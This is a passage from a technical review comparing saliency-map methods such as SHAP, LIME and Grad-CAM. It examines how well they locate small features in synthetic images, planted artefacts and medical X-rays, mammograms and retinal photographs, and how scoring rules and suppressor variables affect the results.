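A single mark can disappear in the same way if a border cuts through it and the classifier responds only to the whole mark. For a 12 by 12 mark at a random position in a 224 by 224 image, the first division cuts through the mark about 10% of the time. By the time the patches measure 28 by 28 pixels, a border has cut through it 59% of the time. Real networks can often recognise an object from part of it, so the risk should be lower in practice. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest shifting the grid several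 times and averaging the maps.

They compared h-Shap with LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP's GradientExplainer, DeepExplainer and Partition Explainer on three tasks:

- **Crosses.** Each image measured 100 by 120 pixels and contained coloured shapes of 10 by 10 pixels, each about 0.8% of the image. The label was positive if at least one shape was a cross. A small convolutional network reached over 99% accuracy, and the test used 300 images with one cross and 300 with six.
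- **Malaria.** A ResNet-18 detected blood smears, 1,200 by 1,600 pixels in size, that contained at least one trophozoite, a stage of the malaria parasite. It also exceeded 99% accuracy, and the test used 112 correctly classified positive images.
- **Traffic lights.** A ResNet-18 detected green lights in street scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels with about 95% accuracy, and the test used 300 correct positive answers.

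Each map's F1 score combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object) and recall (the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights). h-Shap had the highest F1 in all three tasks and ran 10 to 100 times faster than the other SHAP methods. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but its maps were less accurate.

With one cross instead of six, h-Shap's accuracy stayed the same and the other methods did worse. Part of that drop may come from the scoring rather than from trouble with small features. Teneggi and colleagues counted a pixel as highlighted if its score exceeded 0.000001. If a map highlights every decisive pixel but also gives half of the others a tiny score above that threshold, and each cross covers 100 pixels, F1 is 0.17 with six crosses and only 0.03 with one, although the map is equally noisy in both cases. h-Shap avoids this penalty because it sets every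 discarded region to exactly zero.

Under the same rule, a pixel-level map can also get credit for highlighted pixels that nobody can see. This happened on the blood smears and street scenes, where the GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer maps looked empty.

h-Shap's own weakness appeared on the blood smears when Teneggi and colleagues reduced the minimum patch size. Its maps still worked with patches somewhat smaller than a cell, but broke down at 5 by 5 pixels, because the network couldn't recognise an infected cell from so small a piece. A user therefore needs a rough idea of how big the decisive feature is, or has to try several sizes.

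All three tasks suit h-Shap's assumption, so its advantage may not hold for networks that combine evidence from several places. The results for cells and traffic lights are also meaningful only if the network relied on the object that people annotated. The results for crosses are stronger evidence, because the shapes in those images were independent and only the crosses determined the label.

### A hospital tag on chest X-rays

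Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted artefacts in chest X-rays and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. The artefacts were a small hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, and a slanted strip that covered the lower part of the image. In separate training sets, 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images had the artefact.

They didn't reassign the labels, so a network could still use the heart, but they scored only images for which the artefact changed the predicted class, so it was decisive in all of them. They applied SHAP (the Partition Explainer), LIME, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a method that generates altered X-rays to a ResNet-50, all with default settings.

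The main measure was the share of the artefact's pixels that a method scored in the top 10% of all pixels. The Partition Explainer did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the lines. Sun and colleagues recommend it over the other post hoc methods they tested. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artefact, so users could not use its highlights to detect that reliance.

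Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between the tag and the lines to the tag's small size, which makes it more likely to fit inside one of SHAP's superpixels. A similar argument applies to the Partition Explainer, which uses rectangles, but there shape can matter as much as size. A compact tag lies in a few rectangles, so the search can use most of its model evaluations on them, while a line that runs down the image crosses many rectangles that the same number of evaluations has to cover.

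A blurry map can also score well. The top 10% of a 224 by 224 image would be about 5,000 pixels, so a map that highlighted a 28 by 28 rectangle around a 12 by 12 tag would get a perfect score, although most of the highlighted pixels were irrelevant. The result is good evidence that the Partition Explainer leads a user to the right corner, but it doesn't show that the map separates the tag from its surroundings.

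### Boxes and letters on a black background

Zhou and colleagues planted a single artefact as the evidence in their four tests. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) also examined networks that combine several pieces of evidence. Their images measured 64 by 64 pixels and contained up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter A or B, a 10 by 10 box (2.4% of the image) and a 4 by 4 box (0.4%). They generated images that differed in only one object and used these to confirm which objects each network relied on.

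"SHAP" here is DeepSHAP, the algorithm behind DeepExplainer. The comparison also included Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and several related methods, but not LIME. A map passed if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects.

In the simplest tasks, the label depended only on the larger box or only on the letter. Most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation failed. Irrelevant objects also received part of the score whenever they appeared, even though the network's reasoning hadn't changed.

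The black background probably helped some methods more than others. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input automatically give every background pixel a score of zero, so they almost never go wrong on an image with one object. The plain gradient can still give background pixels nonzero scores. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below the pass mark on the lowest-scoring group of images, even in the simple tasks.

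The methods also did worse when a network combined several objects. In one task, the label depended on whether the smaller box was present if the larger box was there, and on the letter otherwise. Most methods passed when the image contained only the smaller box and the letter, but all failed when the larger box was present.

Part of that failure may come from unfair scoring. When the larger box appears without the smaller one, the smaller box's absence is part of the evidence, and that box could have been almost anywhere. Kim and colleagues gave credit only for highlighting the larger box, while the rule used by Zhou and colleagues would also accept the empty places where the smaller box could have been. But the methods also failed when both boxes were visible, and a missing box can't explain those failures.

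The smaller box was never the only evidence in a task, so the study doesn't show how well the methods find a 0.4% feature when it appears alone.

### Noisy and textured backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested 16 methods on 64-by-64-pixel images containing Tetris-like shapes made of four square blocks. In three of their four tasks, the shapes had fixed positions and each covered about 6% of the image. In the fourth, a smaller shape covering about 1.6% of the image could appear anywhere, in any of four orientations. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or ordinary photographs.

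Four of the methods estimate Shapley values: Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP and Shapley value sampling. The last three performed similarly on most tasks. No method was best overall, and results varied widely with the task and the network. On smoothed noise, an edge filter that ignores the network beat nearly every method at finding the moving shape. A good score for highlighting a planted shape is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if the shape has the clearest edges in the image.

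LIME failed in every task at this resolution but did better on a version with images of only 8 by 8 pixels. The software settings are a likely reason. Clark and colleagues ran LIME from the Captum library with default settings. By default, Captum treats every pixel as a separate feature and makes only a few dozen masked copies. LIME would then have to estimate 4,096 coefficients from a few dozen outputs, compared with only 64 coefficients on the smaller images. These results are therefore weak evidence about how LIME performs with superpixels. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), a later paper that uses the same images, tunes each method's settings on separate images before the test.

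Unlike the other studies, Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus noise, and its neighbour contains only the same noise. A network can subtract the neighbour to get a clean signal. Clark and colleagues would count any score on the neighbour as an error, because it is unrelated to the label. But changing the neighbour would change the network's output, so a faithful map has to highlight it. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise, which is similar in neighbouring pixels, but their maps weren't necessarily less faithful.

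Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, placed simple shapes on three kinds of background: a fixed pattern of lines, a single wood texture, and a selection of 5,640 textures. The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy. "SHAP" is Kernel SHAP, and all 13 methods had default settings. The table shows the average distance between the map and the ground truth, where 0 is perfect:

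| Method | Lines | One wood texture | Many textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.281 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.256 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.322 | 0.249 |
| Plain gradient | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.030 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 |

This measure, called earth mover's distance, reflects how far the map's score would have to move to match the ground truth. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did far better than LIME and Kernel SHAP on every background. Results were much weaker on a second measure, the overlap between map and ground truth on a scale from 0 to 1. With many textures, the overlap was 0.144 for Integrated Gradients, 0.119 for the plain gradient, 0.041 for Kernel SHAP and 0.015 for LIME. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the difference between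 the two measures to faint noise, which affects the overlap more.

They attribute the poor results of masking methods to masked images that look unlike anything in the training data. When every training image has the same background, any mask produces an image unlike those the network was trained on. When the backgrounds have many textures, the network learns to ignore them, so masks should affect its output less. The results for RISE, which covers random parts of the image, fit this explanation well. Its distance fell from 0.823 with one texture to 0.302 with many. LIME's distance did not improve, so something else must have limited its performance, perhaps its patches or the number of masked copies.

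Guided backpropagation ranked first, which is suspicious given its results on the chest X-rays and in the test of whether maps depend on the trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues didn't include an edge filter for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of its success came from outlining the shapes.

### Why do the rankings disagree?

| Study | Feature size | Methods | Result |
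|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Watermark in 7–15 pixel text; regions for all artefacts average 40% of the image | GradientExplainer, LIME, Grad-CAM, plain gradient, SmoothGrad | SHAP best, with 69% of the score in the region; none reliable |
| Teneggi and colleagues | Cross, about 0.8% of the image; blood cells; traffic lights | h-Shap, GradientExplainer, DeepExplainer, Partition Explainer, LIME, Grad-CAM | h-Shap best; the others worse with one cross than with six |
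| Sun and colleagues | Small hospital tag; long bright lines; slanted strip | Partition Explainer, LIME, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | SHAP very good on the tag, weak on the lines |
| Kim and colleagues | Boxes of 2.4% and 0.4%; letters | DeepSHAP, Grad-CAM, several gradient methods | Most pass simple tasks on black; plain gradient and SmoothGrad fail; all do worse when evidence is combined |
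| Clark and colleagues | Shapes of about 1.6% or 6% | Four SHAP algorithms, LIME, several gradient methods | No consistent winner; LIME fails at 64 by 64 pixels |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Simple shapes on textures | Kernel SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, several gradient methods | Plain gradient and Integrated Gradients far ahead of SHAP and LIME |

The test results differ most on SHAP and the plain gradient. SHAP did better than the plain gradient on the bird photographs but worse on textured backgrounds. However, the bird test used the GradientExplainer, while the texture test used Kernel SHAP, which may have had far too few masked copies at its default settings. The texture results are therefore poor evidence against the GradientExplainer or the Partition Explainer.

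The plain gradient also failed on black backgrounds and did well on textured ones. Kim and colleagues required more than half of the score to fall on the right objects, which is hard for a noisy map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ranked the methods against one another, so the plain gradient could rank well even with much of its score in the wrong place. The black background also gave methods that multiply by the input an advantage, which a texture mostly removes.

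LIME's results are the hardest to compare because its patches varied so much. It used quickshift superpixels on the birds and probably single pixels on the Tetris-like shapes. Changing only the patches can determine whether LIME finds a small feature, as happened with the printed codes on scanned documents.

The studies also seem to disagree about size. The Partition Explainer did better on a small tag than on long lines, but worse with one cross than with six. Much of this disagreement could come from the scoring rules. Suppose a map gives the same score to every pixel in a 28 by 28 rectangle around a 12 by 12 mark, and zero to everything else. It gets a perfect 1 under the rule Sun and colleagues used, but its F1, the measure Teneggi and colleagues used, is 0.31. Only 0.18 of the map's total score falls on the mark, but the rule Zhou and colleagues used would also give it 1 if the mark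 could have appeared anywhere in that rectangle.

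## Do the methods find small evidence in medical images?

Medical images let researchers test the methods on small features that occur naturally. A radiologist can outline a tumour, and researchers can check whether a map highlights it. But the network may have used something other than the tumour to classify the image.

### Outlined disease on chest X-rays

In an early test, results differed greatly between large and small findings. In *Deep multiscale convolutional feature learning for weakly supervised localization of chest pathologies* (2018), Sedai, Mahapatra and colleagues used ChestX-ray14, a collection of about 112,000 X-rays, 983 of which have boxes around the disease. They shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels, trained a DenseNet-121 (a standard convolutional network) and drew boxes around the bright areas of its class activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM maps.

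A box counted as correct if its overlap with the expert's box (the shared area divided by the combined area) was above 0.3. The maps met this standard for 86% of enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly), but for only 17% of masses and 3% of nodules.

This rule heavily penalises blurred maps of small features. For example, Grad-CAM's box around the 12 by 12 pixel mark would cover 20 times the mark's area, so the overlap would be 0.05 even if the box were perfectly centred. In many of the nodule failures, the map may therefore have highlighted the right place, but too broadly.

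When Sedai and colleagues added maps from earlier, finer layers, success rose to 27% for nodules and 48% for masses, while cardiomegaly stayed about the same at 84%. But they also trained the network to classify using those layers, so some of the gain may come from the network making better use of fine detail rather than from better maps.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used two sets of X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. A random map would score roughly the share of pixels inside the marked area,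 so scores for the two diseases aren't directly comparable.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the experts' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient and uses no classifier, yet only XRAI, which applies Integrated Gradients to whole regions, scored clearly higher on both diseases. A map can evidently score fairly well just by showing where a disease usually occurs. Showing the usual location would help much less with a nodule, which can appear almost anywhere in the lungs.

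XRAI then failed a different test, in which Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. XRAI's maps changed too little, so part of its success may come from the structure of the X-ray itself. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed for both diseases. But Molnar reports that the last two fail this kind of test, so the result seems to depend on how the test is done.

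CheXlocalize, a later collection of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, let researchers compare saliency maps with radiologists. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group marked the same findings. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than six other methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but worse than the second group of radiologists. Its overlap with the reference outlines was lower for small findings and for long or irregular ones.

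The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's hit rate was 66% lower. The hit rate is the share of findings for which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. Spreading beyond the lesion doesn't by itself lower the hit rate, so blur alone is a less convincing explanation here than in the nodule test.

### Large and small findings at three sites

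Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) provide the most extensive recent evidence in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both networks on other NIH patients and on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi.

On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Across all outlined findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate for the DenseNet-121 was 0.487 at NIH, 0.541 at Stanford and 0.327 in Hanoi.

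The hit rates behind these averages vary greatly by finding. The DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi. Pleural thickening affects the lining around the lungs and often appears as a thin strip. The transformer's maps never hit an infiltration or a pneumothorax at NIH.

Part of this difference comes from chance. A random point hits a finding 20% of the time if the finding covers 20% of the image, but only 1% of the time if it covers 1%. A hit rate of 0.053 could be several times better than chance for a thin strip, although a doctor could hardly rely on it. A map that always pointed to the middle of the heart would hit almost every enlarged heart.

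The networks themselves can also be worse at detecting small findings than large ones. At NIH, the DenseNet-121 ranked an X-ray with cardiomegaly above one without it 92% of the time, compared with 80% for nodules. If a network doesn't detect a nodule, we shouldn't expect a faithful map to highlight it.

Chapagai and colleagues therefore also looked at only the findings the network had flagged. At Stanford, this raised the DenseNet-121's hit rate from 0.541 to 0.687, so some of the misses probably came from the network. But the transformer's hit rate fell from 0.368 to 0.151.

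The transformer's poor result is more likely to be a problem with the maps. The transformer classified X-rays almost as well as the DenseNet-121, so it was presumably finding useful evidence somewhere. Its Grad-CAM maps also differed greatly from its LIME and SHAP maps, which agreed moderately with each other. But Chapagai and colleagues compared the methods only by how much of each map's score fell on the chest, so LIME and SHAP may have highlighted different parts of it.

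For the DenseNet-121, we can rule out one kind of map error. Its final layers work like those of ResNet-50, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. If M(u, v) is the map's value in a cell before negative values are removed, z is the class score, b is a constant and the grid has H × W cells, then

Σ M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

A cell with a high value did raise the class score. But the 10 by 10 grid is coarse, with cells of 32 by 32 pixels, so a miss can still mean that the map showed the evidence slightly out of place.

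Chapagai and colleagues also asked whether the maps could reveal the network's mistakes. They divided the share of each map's score that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. For the DenseNet-121, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and incorrect flags. Combining this ratio with the network's own confidence barely helped in detecting errors and sometimes made it worse. The ratio can't show whether a map found a nodule, because a highlight anywhere on the chest counts equally.

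### The thinner evidence on LIME and SHAP

There is much more evidence on Grad-CAM than on LIME and SHAP, largely because LIME and SHAP are slow. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of images from inside the digestive tract, compared Grad-CAM maps with outlines of polyps on 500 images, but did the same for SHAP and LIME on only 50 of them. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on more than 25,000 X-rays but ran LIME and SHAP on at most 500 per site, and they reported hit rates only for Grad-CAM.

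Mammograms are a harder test because the tumours can be extremely small. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, 2022) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and the random-masking method RISE on a small convolutional network that correctly classified 54 of 56 test mammograms as benign or malignant.

For each mammogram, the study compared the pixels in LIME's top six patches with the same number of top-scoring pixels from the RISE and SHAP maps. On average, LIME and RISE had 28% of these pixels in common, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. All three had only 9.5% in common.

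This result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because its meaning depends on how much of the image the six patches covered. If they covered a quarter, two random selections would also agree on 25% of their pixels. If they covered only a tenth, the actual agreement would be well above chance.

The rule also makes the methods disagree when the decisive feature is small. If the tumour fills exactly one of the six patches and nothing else matters, each method has to fill the other five-sixths of its selection with irrelevant pixels. Even if all three found the whole tumour, they might agree on little more than 17% of the selected pixels. The actual figure is only 9.5%, so in many images at least one method probably missed part of such a tumour, unless the tumours were much smaller than a patch or the network relied on something else.

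Two radiologists also scored the maps for five benign and five malignant mammograms, from 0 for complete disagreement with their own opinion to 3 for complete agreement. No map received a 3. The averages, calculated from the individual scores, were:

| Method | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, probably because it doesn't divide the image into patches. But only the first radiologist preferred it. The second gave SHAP the highest average score and rated RISE no better than LIME. LIME did worst on the malignant mammograms, where nine of its ten scores were 0, but five images are only weak evidence of a real difference.

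Rafferty and colleagues assume that the maps were at fault and not the network, because the network was so accurate. High accuracy doesn't settle this, as the timestamp example shows. All three methods highlighted the background on the same mammograms, usually those with irregular breast shapes. The network may have responded to the background in those images, or the methods may have made the same mistake because they all use masking. Blacking out the background and rerunning the network would help distinguish between these explanations.

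### The smallest lesions in the retina

The best method can differ between large and small lesions in the same image. *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues, 2020) tested ten gradient-based and related methods on photographs of retinas damaged by diabetes. Experts had marked four kinds of lesion. The smallest were microaneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that made up 1% of lesion pixels.

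Van Craenendonck and colleagues divided each photograph into a 10 by 10 grid and compared the 15 highest-scoring cells of the map with the 15 cells that contained the most lesion. A random map would match about 15% of the cells, whatever the size of the lesions. This makes the score fairer to small lesions than the overlap between boxes, though it can't show where the highlighted evidence lies within a cell.

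Grad-CAM on a VGG16 network had the best overall score, 0.51. Part of that came from choosing the layer that scored best on the same images, but the score on 27 other images was still 0.48. For microaneurysms, guided backpropagation on a ResNet-50 scored highest, at 0.42.

This result fits the expectation that a detailed map finds tiny lesions better than a coarse one. But microaneurysms are small, sharp dots, which guided backpropagation might highlight even if the network didn't use them. The two best combinations also used different networks, so the result doesn't show that guided backpropagation would beat Grad-CAM on every network.

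### A network with known patch contributions

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this uncertainty by using a network that doesn't need a separate explanation method. The network cuts a 512 by 512 pixel X-ray into 64 patches of 64 by 64 pixels and scores each patch independently for every disease. It then averages the 64 scores for each disease and converts the average into a probability, so each patch's contribution to the average is known exactly.

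The network was about as accurate as an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S, which sees the whole image at once. Both used the same basic design and the same training data of 223,414 X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues compared MedicalPatchNet's own maps with Grad-CAM maps of the ordinary network on CheXlocalize. The table shows the hit rates for six of the ten findings and the average for all ten:

| Finding | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
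|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.794 | 0.498 | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Oedema | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Average of all ten | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The raw maps did much better than Grad-CAM on lung lesions, but there were very few lesions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.267–0.824 for the raw maps and 0–0.444 for Grad-CAM. The result for support devices, such as tubes and wires, is much more reliable, with intervals of 0.614–0.717 for the raw maps and 0.223–0.316 for Grad-CAM. Many of these devices are thin, so this is probably the study's best evidence that exact patch scores help with small or narrow features.

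The scaled maps multiply the patch scores by the network's probability for the disease, which can't move the highest point of a single map. The differences between the two columns therefore presumably arise when the software smooths the maps by averaging over shifted copies of the image, which can have different probabilities. If so, the smoothing alone can halve the hit rate for lung lesions. A smoothed map is also no longer an exact breakdown of one decision.

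Maps can miss even a large finding, as the results for cardiomegaly show. Wienholt and colleagues explain that radiologists mark the whole enlarged heart, while maps often highlight only the edges that distinguish it from a normal one. Both the marking and the map can be reasonable, but a highlight just outside the radiologists' outline counts as a miss.

One X-ray showed how the maps can reveal a shortcut. Both networks wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four methods tested highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to drain the trapped air. MedicalPatchNet's map traced the tube most clearly. The thin tube often appears with the disease, so a network can learn to treat it as evidence. This single example doesn't show how often Grad-CAM would find the tube.

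### Did the map fail, or did the network look elsewhere?

The chest tube shows why a low hit rate is hard to interpret. Arun and colleagues point out that much of a tube may lie outside the outline of the pneumothorax. If a network relies on the tube, a map that shows this faithfully can count as a failure.

Wienholt and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" marker, every other X-ray has an "L", and the network uses only the letters. A method that correctly highlights the letters would never hit a fracture, so it would score worse at locating fractures than a method that highlights random bones and sometimes hits one.

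The comparison between MedicalPatchNet and Grad-CAM has the same problem because it involves two different networks. MedicalPatchNet's higher hit rate could mean that its maps are more faithful, or that it relies more on the lesion than the ordinary network does. MedicalPatchNet's exact scores show only what MedicalPatchNet used.

Tests that randomise a network's weights rule out only some errors in its maps. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026), maps for brain scans passed such a test but located tumours poorly. The maps therefore depended on the trained weights, but they could still have misrepresented what the networks used. The networks may also have learned to recognise the scans' source instead of the tumours, since almost all the tumour-free scans came from a single source.

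Researchers can't separate map errors from network errors without independent evidence of what the network used. Sun and colleagues had this evidence for the planted hospital tag, and Zhou and colleagues had it for their watermarks. An expert's outline of a tumour, or of a malaria cell in the h-Shap test, doesn't provide such evidence on its own.

MedicalPatchNet could provide such evidence for real lesions if researchers ran LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on it. Before the conversion to a probability, its output is the average of 64 separate patch scores. If z_i is the score of patch i and z_0 is the score of a blank patch, blanking patch i always lowers the output by

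(z_i − z_0) / 64

regardless of which other patches are visible. This is the patch's exact Shapley value when blank patches are the baseline. LIME should give it almost the same coefficient if its patches match the network's. Any large difference would be an error in the map, wherever the disease was.

Such a test couldn't show whether a method finds the right pixels within a patch. Scaled to these images, the 12 by 12 pixel mark would cover about 27 by 27 pixels, or 18% of one patch. The test would also be easier than explaining an ordinary network, which can combine evidence from distant parts of the X-ray.

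## What can a user conclude when a map does, or does not, highlight a small feature?

A user examining an unfamiliar network has no ground truth to compare the map with. The map may highlight the timestamp in the corner of an X-ray when the network doesn't rely on it, or leave the timestamp blank when the network does.

### Watermarks that carry no information

A watermark might score highly because the network learned to use it, or because it stands out visually. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 pixels wide. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs. In the first, a translucent white watermark, made up of a logo and some text, appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was evidence for "dog". In the second, it appeared on half of each class, so it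 carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

The watermark covered 12% of the image, so it was several times larger than a small feature as defined earlier. The table shows how well each kind of network told the animals apart. The measure, AUROC, is the percentage of dog–cat pairs in which the network rates the dog as more dog-like, so guessing scores 50.

| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each class | Test: no watermark |
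|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Never | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first network clearly used the watermark, because it did much worse once the watermark no longer went with dogs.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. The team didn't test LIME or the SHAP algorithms that mask regions.

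For each map, they divided the average absolute score of a watermark pixel by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the watermark gets no special emphasis, and the maximum here is about 8.3. These are the average ratios for test photographs with the watermark:

| Method | Trained with watermark mostly on dogs | Half of each class | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
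| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The ratios were close to 1 on the same photographs without the watermark. An edge filter, which uses no network, gave the watermark a ratio of 1.7, and its output looked much like the maps.

The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative in training explained only 2–3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on how much a structure stands out and very little on what the network has learned.

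### Does a high score have to be a false alarm?

The 2–3% figure understates how informative the maps are. The calculation combines photographs with and without the watermark, so the total variation includes the large effect of the watermark's presence. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among watermarked photographs alone, the difference in training explains about 11% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and about 20% for LRP-αβ.

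Even so, one map is weak evidence. Suppose a user compares the Integrated Gradients ratios for two random watermarked photographs, with one ratio from each kind of network. The higher ratio would have only about a 69% chance of coming from the network that relies on the watermark.

The networks that never saw a watermark in training had the highest ratios, but these were not necessarily false alarms, because the watermark did affect the networks. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when it appeared on half of each class, and to 84.7 when it appeared mostly on dogs. The second drop suggests that the watermark shifted these networks' predictions towards cat. A high ratio could therefore correctly describe how the network responds to this photograph. It would mislead only a user who took it to mean that the network had learned to use watermarks.

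The networks that saw the watermark on half of each class are harder to explain in this way. The watermark barely changed their accuracy, yet its ratio was still about 1.7 for most methods. This may be because the ratio uses absolute values. If some watermark pixels push the output towards "dog" and others push it equally towards "cat", the watermark has no overall effect but still gets a high ratio.

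The black baseline is another reason. With it, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiplied each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and the watermark made pixels brighter. If a network were equally sensitive to every pixel, their maps would reproduce the photograph's brightness, which alone gives the watermark a ratio of 1.4.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for white. The networks were about as accurate as before, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores follow raw pixel values. We would also expect this result for Gradient SHAP because the pale watermark now nearly matches the baseline.

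A sharper test would use each photograph without its watermark as the baseline. Integrated Gradients would then score only the pixels that the watermark changed, and the scores would add up to the watermark's exact effect on the output. That total should be large for networks that rely on the watermark and small for networks that learned to ignore it.

### Suppressor variables

A network may also need to detect a watermark in order to ignore it. The noise-only pixel in the test with Tetris-like shapes, which a network could subtract from its neighbour, is an example of a suppressor variable: it carries no information about the answer but helps the model use a feature that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain this with two features:

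x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

Here z is the correct answer, either 1 or −1, and η is noise. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ gets z exactly.

Suppose z = 1 and η = 3, so x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so an absolute gradient map gives both features the same score. The Shapley values are 4 and −3 with a baseline of zero, so the suppressor, x₂, gets 43% of the total absolute score. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so a removal test would also count it as important. Wilming and colleagues proved that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor a nonzero score when its noise is correlated with the noise in the informative feature.

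A translucent watermark in a photograph might lie partly across a dog's ear and partly across a plain wall. The network could estimate the watermark's brightness from the wall and subtract it from the ear. Its output would then depend on the watermark pixels over the wall, although the watermark is equally common in photographs of cats and dogs.

Whether a map should highlight a suppressor, a feature that influences the model's decision but has no statistical relation to the correct answer, depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates these two properties. A faithful map shows suppressors, but a user looking for shortcuts wants to find features that are related to the label and shouldn't be. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that various popular attribution methods consistently give importance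 to suppressors, so a user can't tell from these maps alone whether a highlighted feature is related to the label.

A user who wrongly assumes that the highlighted watermark is a shortcut might retrain the network to ignore those pixels, which could make it less accurate on watermarked photographs.

Counting how often the mark appears in each class usually shows whether it is a shortcut or a pure suppressor, because only a shortcut is more common in one class. But *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that features can matter in combination even if each one is unrelated to the answer. In the earlier example of a network that flags pages with exactly one of two stamps, each stamp may be equally common on flagged and unflagged pages.

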